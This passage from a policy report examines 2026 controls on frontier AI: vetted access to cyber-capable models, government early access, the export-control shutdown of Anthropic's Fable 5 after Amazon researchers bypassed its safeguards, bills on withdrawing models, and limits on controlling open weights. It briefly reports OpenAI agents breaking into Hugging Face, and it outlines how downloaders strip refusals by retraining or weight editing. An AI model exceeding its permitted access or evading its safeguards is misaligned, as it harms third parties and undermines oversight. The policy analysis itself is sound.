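Blue therefore helps with routine defence but barely changes what the model will do when asked for the most dangerous help. Wrongly approving someone for Red matters much more than wrongly approving them for Blue.

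OpenAI checks applicants' identities, makes them sign legal statements about their work and monitors their use. From September 1, it also required individuals to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that is harder to copy than a password. When judging an application, OpenAI says it considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

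OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined the two. The researchers also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. In its August announcement, OpenAI said that Google had made a repair in V8 and that OpenAI was still working with others to report and fix the flaws elsewhere.

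Vetting users doesn't help if the model itself misbehaves. OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards carry this risk, and advised customers to run them in isolated environments without access to important systems or the open internet. OpenAI had experienced this danger in July, when its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How the government joined in

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Donald Trump signed on June 2, gave officials a role in three steps:

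1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government select those partners together.

The 30 days are counted back from the date the partners get access. Some news reports wrongly counted them from the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on September 30, the government could have it from August 31. The order doesn't set a date for everyone else. If defenders have a lead of only a few months, making the partners wait a month uses up a good part of it, although government defenders can start work in the meantime.

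The order also told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these organisations would meet Anthropic's test of affecting 100 million people.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before officials had finished designing this framework. On June 26, at the government's request, the company offered the model only to a small group of partners. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI named. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The administration approved a general release, which began on July 9 after 13 days of restricted access.

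In July, the government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The White House (2026) described its work as collecting reports of flaws, checking them, avoiding duplicate searches and deciding which repairs are most urgent. That could help with the bottleneck Glasswing had exposed, but the announcement doesn't mention choosing who gets a model.

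The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* gave a different account, citing a CNBC report. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of this.

### Is approval voluntary?

A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The June order supports this, because it rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale read the order as giving the government no veto and leaving the timing of releases to developers. Just Security pointed out that the administration couldn't lawfully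 have imposed a licence anyway without statutory authority.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This could mean that officials merely saw the names, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer.

Critics with quite different politics thought it was misleading to call the order voluntary. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had become an involuntary system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later made much the same complaint.

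Both accounts can be true. No law required OpenAI to submit a list of customers, but refusing would have been a large commercial risk. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with an export control order, so OpenAI had just seen that the government had other ways to act against a developer. The government's requests in June and July therefore seem to have been voluntary in law but hard to refuse. The claim that Gold Eagle then took over the partner lists is less certain because it rests on an unnamed source.

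### The position by December

The administration finalised its framework in August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but Conner (2026) found it still unpublished on October 13 (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

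The companies kept running their own application schemes. The government was involved in at least one, since Anthropic wrote in August that it was expanding access to Mythos through Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". This suggests that the company and the government choose together who gets the most sensitive access, but it doesn't show who decides when they disagree.

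On November 30, Anthropic narrowed access further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with development. The pause doesn't remove models already on sale. But if Anthropic gives new models to selected users during the pause, a place on its list will matter more than before, including to many organisations outside cybersecurity.

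### Who should choose?

The developer or the government could choose which organisations get the strongest models first, or early access could go to any applicant that meets published criteria. Real schemes mix these approaches, but each has different strengths.

| | Developer chooses | Government chooses | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick for a few dozen partners | Slow if officials consider each customer | Slow to write, then quick for large numbers |
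| Expertise | Knows the model best | Knows more about threats and infrastructure | Depends on who writes and applies them |
| Favouritism | Investors and big customers | Political allies and domestic companies | Harder to hide, but vague criteria leave room for it |
| Foreign defenders | Can include them if the law allows | Likely to come second | Can qualify on equal terms |
| Appeal | Only if the developer offers one | No new legal right under the June order | Possible if an independent body hears complaints |

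Speed matters because so few defenders have access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 were in Glasswing in June, or at most about one in a thousand. The rest are too many for a company or a ministry to pick one by one.

Favouritism is a danger with both kinds of chooser. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Four of Glasswing's launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have invested in Anthropic or agreed to. There were good reasons to include them, because much of the world's computing depends on their products, but outsiders can't tell how much the investments influenced the choice. Two other partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security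 products and gained an early advantage over competitors that had to wait.

Officials have conflicts of interest too. The NSA, which decides which models the June order covers, belongs to the department that was fighting Anthropic in court over its military contract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in July that the company was still discussing a possible government stake. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit when OpenAI's customers got a model before a rival's customers did. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order's voluntary approach but told PBS that the order was vague about how officials would choose the partners.

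A country that leaves out foreign defenders can also hurt itself, because much of its software comes from abroad or from open-source projects with maintainers in many countries. An American bank benefits if a maintainer in Germany fixes a flaw in code the bank runs. Anthropic took account of this when it expanded Glasswing in June. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* named Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the reported participants. But Quartz reported that in July, after the government had partly lifted its restrictions, Mythos 5 was available only to a narrow set of American organisations.

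The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a security firm that officials leave off a list can't sue under it. If the list is secret, the firm may not know who turned it down. With published criteria, the firm could at least see what it had failed to show. OpenAI's published criteria help, but an applicant can't easily prove that it would "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

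Publishing the criteria would also help attackers, who could set up a company that appears to meet them. As with appeals against closed accounts, the developer could publish what applicants must prove and keep some of its checks secret. A sensible division of work would have developers handle applications under the published criteria, the government suggest important defenders and warn about dangerous applicants, and somebody else hear appeals. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects. Such a body could also hear appeals, provided the developers and officials whose decisions it reviewed didn't control it.

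### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI agreed to the restricted preview in June but wrote that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". The company said the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

OpenAI loses sales while a model is restricted, so it has an interest in saying this. It also keeps its most permissive cybersecurity model from most people, so it can't object to selecting users as such. But Daybreak Red restricts a specialised model with unusually few refusals, whereas the June preview held back a general-purpose model and its two cheaper versions. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 to write accounting software had to wait because someone else might use the model for hacking.

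Altman didn't object to government testing. After the release, he said that a developer of powerful models needs to be confident in its safety claims, and described how officials had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The government could keep this kind of testing and leave the choice of individual customers to a scheme with published rules. If a test showed that a general model's safeguards were too weak, officials could ask the developer to delay the release for everyone or restrict only the dangerous abilities, without choosing which 20 companies get it first.

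## Can a government withdraw a model already in use?

Withdrawing a model is more disruptive than delaying a new one, because customers may already have built it into their work. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models without a licence. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, three days after their release.

### From launch to restoration

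Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

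Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the weakness (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

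The models went offline and came back in stages:

- On June 12, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and this included its own foreign employees. Within hours, it had disabled both for all customers. Its other models stayed available.
- On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted.
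- On June 30, a third letter lifted the controls on both models.
- On July 1, Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, which are its API platform, the Claude.ai chat site, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", but gave no dates. Its foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

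In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic also said it would give officials early access to its strongest models and computing power for testing them. The only known change to Fable 5 itself was the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique.

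Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He didn't define either condition, and the letter included no right to a hearing or appeal.

### Why did a rule about foreigners shut out Americans?

The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic could usually see where a connection came from and how the customer paid, but neither shows a person's nationality:

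| User | What Anthropic could see | Allowed under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| American on holiday in Germany | German internet address, American card | Yes |
| Indian student in Chicago | American internet address, perhaps an American card | No |
| Indian citizen in Chicago with permanent residence | The same as for the student | Yes |
| Canadian working for an American company | The company's account, perhaps nothing about the employee | No |

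Blocking foreign internet addresses would have stopped the American on holiday and let in the student. Checking passports wouldn't have been enough either, because the student and the permanent resident both have Indian passports.

Anthropic also had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. The company described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking IDs for even 100 million of them in that time would have meant examining about 18,500 documents a second. Anthropic had begun asking some users for ID in April, but it had no system that could work at this scale.

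Business customers posed a further problem, because a foreign employee might never log in to Claude but still use it through a sales tool or an automated agent. Anthropic would often have seen only the company's API key. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for such indirect use as well.

Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for any failure to comply. Anthropic might have committed a crime by admitting a foreigner, while wrongly excluding an American lost it some goodwill and a little revenue. Since it had no way to tell Americans from foreigners, the safest choice was to exclude everyone.

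The June 26 letter avoided this problem by naming organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to recognise the organisation's account. That works for about a hundred customers with contracts, but not for a chatbot that anyone can sign up for.

### How serious was the weakness?

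Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Sacks went further and said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler declined to say whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

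Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, said the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's later account added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. The company also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

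These tests are good evidence that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 wasn't especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what someone else might have got with a variation of the same technique. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from the abilities of Mythos 5, so an official who learned of one gap had reason to worry about others and couldn't have ruled them out in a day.

But that worry would justify a short pause for testing better than a ban on foreigners. The ban cut off foreign users such as a Canadian paralegal from Fable 5, though a Russian spy agency could already use Kimi K2.7 to get the abilities Amazon had demonstrated. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic led some observers to suspect that the government was punishing the company. Anthropic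 has the better case on the public evidence, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its technical evaluations.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how to measure such a weakness. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

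1. How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn the bypass into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

Amazon's finding would score very low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. A scoring system would have given the two sides something more precise to argue about, although Anthropic would still have an interest in low scores for its own models.

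### Is using a model an export?

Under American export law, technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technical plans to a Chinese engineer there, the law treats this as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person.

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, the Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to cut off foreigners everywhere from a product already on sale.

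The letter cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. The other is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

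Neither plainly covers someone who sends a question to a server in the United States and gets an answer back. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might have been controlling:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people it needed to repair the safeguards.
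- **The answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might therefore qualify. A recipe for soup wouldn't, yet the order blocked both.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order actually restricted, and it has the weakest basis in existing law.

Distillation provides the best argument for treating access as an export. If a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, letting that company use the model may come close to handing it the technology. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers support this argument.

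Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, then convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. The regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make something a release.

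The department had long treated cloud computing as outside its rules, which also counts against it. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if they already covered it.

The members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that, unlike licences, "is informed" letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, but that doesn't settle whether the department should have notified the public.

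No judge has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to set aside the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department avoided the question in its November rule on foreign data centres, but it hasn't renounced the claim it made in June. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

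### What does a withdrawal need?

A government can withdraw a model already in use only if someone it can reach controls the computers that run it. Anthropic could switch off the model on its own servers, but it depended on AWS to do so on Bedrock. If one cloud provider had been slow to act, its customers could have kept using the model after it had been withdrawn everywhere else.

Customers also have to adapt their software when a model is withdrawn. A program may request "the latest Claude model" without naming Fable 5, or switch to Fable 5 automatically when another model fails. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for both. An older model can replace the withdrawn one, as Opus 4.8 did for many customers in June, but a hospital or bank may have to test it again before relying on it.

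A government that wants to withdraw a model needs a company it can order to do so and a way to penalize that company for refusing. Anthropic was vulnerable to penalties because it has offices, staff and revenue in the United States and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening.

Even a complete shutdown doesn't take back what users have already learned from a model. Anyone who used Fable 5 to find a flaw between June 9 and June 12 still knew about that flaw on June 13. A developer may also be unable to disable a closed model after delivering a copy for someone else to run. Anthropic, for example, had no means of disabling Claude once the military was running it.

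Withdrawal doesn't work for an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7, because downloaded copies keep working. The order therefore removed Fable 5, which had filters, logs and a company watching for misuse, but left Kimi K2.7, which could do the same things Amazon had demonstrated and had none of those protections on a private machine. That would be reasonable if Fable 5 gave attackers much more than Kimi K2.7 did, but the two sides disagreed about whether it did.

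### Who pays for it?

Legion told the court that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion had the model for at most three days and could have gone back to Opus 4.8, so the claim may be somewhat overstated. The same order a year after launch would have done far more damage, because many more companies would have built products around the model.

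Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, notes that many contracts don't adequately cover an 18-day shutdown. Suppliers typically give credits for short outages, and customers may be able to leave if a service disappears for good. If a customer pays $10,000 a month for a service built on one model, a refund for 18 days comes to about $6,000, which might not cover the engineers' time for moving to another model and back. The firm recommends that contracts explicitly address shutdowns caused by government action, including who must warn whom, when payments stop and who helps the customer move.

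Anthropic lost sales and, with a share offering coming, had reason to worry about investors. Programmers who use Fable 5 were affected less, but for longer, because the new classifier interrupts more of their harmless work. The government lost little directly, which is a weakness of the arrangement, because officials who aren't harmed by a mistaken shutdown have less reason to look for a milder remedy. Rasser argues that the shutdown does eventually harm the United States, because customers who can't predict American decisions have a reason to choose Chinese models.

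### What would a law change?

On June 10, two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). The company therefore accepted such a power in principle but objected to officials using one without a transparent process set out in law.

Several bills would give the government the power to withdraw a model already in use. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would leave the decision to a federal judge (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

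| | June directive | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government must show | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale |
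| When a judge gets involved | If somebody sues | After the order, if the developer challenges it | Before the order |
| Can other federal bodies act? | Yes | Not on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk | No |

Under either bill, the government would probably have struggled to justify the June shutdown with the public evidence, which shows a few minor software flaws and nothing close to 50 deaths. But Anthropic's best argument, that other models could do the same, might be weaker than it expects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes risks from publicly accessible information only if that information is available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so a developer couldn't rely on this exclusion just by showing that its competitors' models give the same answer. It might still argue that the help was "publicly available", which is a separate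 part of the definition.

The FRONTIER Act would also make a provisional order expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. Neither limit would have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. The requirement to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem would have helped more. But officials can skip this step if the danger is too urgent, and they might well have said it was in June.

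The court test in Anthropic's draft makes the biggest difference when a model is already in use. If the government can withdraw the model before going to court, the developer loses money every day and has a strong reason to make concessions before a judge rules. This may have happened in June. If the government must persuade a judge first, it needs its evidence ready, and the model stays online in the meantime.

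Safety advocates dislike the draft for the same reason. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the newsletter Transformer, called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act partly because it makes a model much harder to block. If a model were helping criminals shut down hospitals, people could die during a week of legal argument. Hashim also objected that the draft sets no standards for the outside evaluators who would warn the government, and that developers could pay them. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part on overriding state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

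A compromise would let the secretary suspend a model for a few days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. The government could then stop an attack in progress, but couldn't keep a model offline for weeks on evidence that nobody outside the government had examined.

The bills also differ in how well they would prevent another letter like Lutnick's. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick relied on the risk of foreign military use, and a future secretary could do the same and claim that the act didn't apply. Anthropic's draft is broader because it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model.

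A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to build the means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The homeland security secretary could then order them to take any of these steps. Possible grounds include a model trying to evade shutdown, or conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. These thresholds are much lower than those in the other two bills.

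Slowing a model down would at least give officials an option between leaving it alone and switching it off. Rasser proposes a scale of remedies with more steps. A narrow bypass would require a repair and closer monitoring, while a more useful one would require extra logging and fewer users. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. An independent agency would check the claim within 72 hours and publish its findings within 30 days. Rasser would build this agency around the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has only about 30 staff. Under this proposal, Anthropic would probably have trained the same new classifier in response to Amazon's discovery while Fable 5 kept running.

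## What can still be controlled once the weights can be downloaded?

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 in June because it and its cloud partners controlled the servers. Moonshot AI can't do this with the Kimi models it publishes. It can close accounts on its own API, but people who have downloaded the weights don't need an account, and Moonshot AI can't see what they ask. If it discovers that a model gives dangerous answers, it can only publish a better version and hope that people install it, but anyone who wants the dangerous answers will keep the old one.

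Downloaders can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into the model. One way is to train the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. A quicker way is to edit the weights directly, without further training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusals in 13 open models depended largely on one pattern in the numbers a model calculates internally. Editing the weights to suppress this pattern made the models much more likely to answer harmful requests. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, concludes that neither existing regulations nor safeguards can contain the resulting risks.

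Anyone who wants to use the model still needs a copy of the files and a machine to run them on. To build a business on it, they also need customers and a way to get paid.

### What does it take to run a leading model privately?

The main obstacle is memory, because the machine has to hold the whole model while it runs. A model's size is its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The memory they need is:

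*gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Many developers publish weights at 8 bits per parameter. Users can round them to 4 bits, which halves the memory needed and usually makes the answers only slightly worse.

The table covers two older models of known size and a hypothetical larger one. Its figures include an extra 20% for working memory and are based on renting Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, in servers of eight at an assumed $2 per chip per hour.

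| Model | Bits | Memory for the weights | H100s to rent | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 4 | 336 GB | 8 | $11,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 671 GB | 16 | $23,400 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 4 | 500 GB | 8 | $11,700 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 1,000 GB | 16 | $23,400 |
| Hypothetical model (2 trillion) | 4 | 1,000 GB | 16 | $23,400 |
| Hypothetical model | 8 | 2,000 GB | 32 | $46,700 |

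A small company or a criminal group can afford this, especially if it needs the model only briefly, since renting eight chips for a weekend costs $768. A group that wants to avoid cloud companies could buy a server. At an assumed price of $300,000, plus about $730 a month for electricity, buying becomes cheaper than renting after a little over two years.

Individuals can use less hardware if they accept slower output. In 2025, Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for $9,499, enough to hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits per parameter. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the computer has to read 18.5 gigabytes per token. It can read 819 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 44 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a conversation, but an AI agent that had to write ten million tokens would need more than two and a half days.

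Serving many people takes far more hardware. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and writes 20,000 tokens a day for each. DeepSeek's own service produced about 93 million tokens per chip per day in early 2025. At that rate, the chatbot would need about 220 chips, costing about $320,000 a month. It would need more chips for busy hours, and a newcomer would probably need more again, because DeepSeek's engineers had optimised their service for thousands of chips.

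A hospital with its own server, a patient hobbyist or a small group of criminals can run a downloaded model without a hosting provider. Most ordinary users depend on one because they want fast answers from a large model for a few dollars. A start-up with a million users must either pay a host or rent so many chips that the chips' owner will know it as an important customer.

### Licences

A developer can publish weights under a licence that limits their use, but many choose not to. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use.

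Stricter licences mostly influence companies that a lawsuit could hurt. The Kimi K2 licence, for example, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A large company would probably comply, since a lawsuit would hurt it more than displaying the name.

Licences don't stop people willing to ignore them. Meta banned military use of its Llama models, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on one of them. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the model back.

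### What happens when a site removes a model?

Most people get open weights from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. The site can remove a model, require a login to download it, or switch off its online demonstration. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines moderation on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image models. It points out that a model, unlike a video, can both contain harmful material and be an open-ended tool. A moderator can watch a video to see whether it breaks the rules, but can't tell from a model's weights what people will make with it.

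In 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a chatbot that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum, and then blocked downloads. People who wanted the model could still find copies elsewhere.

Civitai, a site that later removed models in large numbers, hosted many small add-ons that make an image model produce pictures of a particular person. An Oxford study, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), found almost 35,000 such add-ons available for download, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of those depicting identifiable people targeted women.

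Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found that users had reposted more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. That is about one in seven, if the counts of removed and reposted models are comparable. Others may have survived on private drives or smaller sites, but they would have been harder for casual users to find.

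Civitai's own clean-up was also incomplete. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review found that old requests for deepfakes were still on the site and that many of the add-ons users had made to fulfil them were still for sale.

Sites can block exact copies by comparing each upload with a digital fingerprint of the banned file. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, and people often modify popular models. If Hugging Face wanted to remove a dangerous ability from its site, it would have to find out which modified versions still had it.

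### Hosts, app stores, payments and official devices

Hosting providers have the most control over open-weight models because they can see prompts, filter answers and close accounts. Their controls cover most people who can't or don't want to run a model themselves, but one strict host achieves little if others are less careful.

In Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. This is a good answer to the worry that China will collect users' data, but it doesn't address the worry that the model itself may help with an attack or write unsafe code, because the weights are the same on every server.

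Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores. In February 2025, South Korea's data protection authority had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app in the country over privacy concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek's website still worked. The app returned in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. App stores can therefore put pressure on a company that wants customers, but they have no influence over someone running the weights on a server.

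Payment companies can put pressure on any business that takes cards, as they did with Civitai. They are effective because they can act quickly and don't have to prove anything in court. But this also lets a few financial companies decide what a website may host, without a public rule or a right of appeal. Payment companies can't do much about free downloads or sellers who accept cryptocurrency.

Some governments ban particular AI products from official devices, as Australia did with DeepSeek's products in February 2025. Such a ban can stop a civil servant from pasting a confidential file into an app that sends it to China, but it doesn't prevent misuse by people outside the government. A ban that covers every product with DeepSeek's name may also prevent an agency from running the weights on its own servers, where DeepSeek would receive no data.

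Companies that rent out chips can cut off a customer, but they need a reason to, and someone who rents eight chips for an open-weight model looks like thousands of other customers. The new US rule on remote access won't help with such small rentals, because even a Chinese company could rent up to 94 eight-chip H100 servers in one foreign data centre without crossing the rule's threshold.

### China's draft export limits

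The best time to control an open-weight model is before its release, and the leading ones mostly come from China. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed restricting or banning the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal, Announcement No. 48, also introduced a registration requirement that took effect the same day.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft item by item. The technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

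- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The third condition could catch strong models trained with relatively little compute. If the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 ran at 40% of their top speed, they performed about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or one twenty-fifth of the first threshold. The model also has only a third of the parameters required to meet the second threshold. A model like it would need a licence only because of its ranking, and only until ten better models had appeared. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

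The draft would also restrict exports of technology for advanced AI agents, for finding software flaws with AI, and for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and of models trained on what China calls its "core data".

How a model reaches foreign users matters as much as how powerful it is. The ministry explained the differences in a set of answers that CCTV News (2026) published:

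| How a restricted model goes abroad | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Through an API, an app, a website or online software | Nothing under the controls on model exports |
| As a lightweight version on a user's device | Nothing under the controls on model exports |
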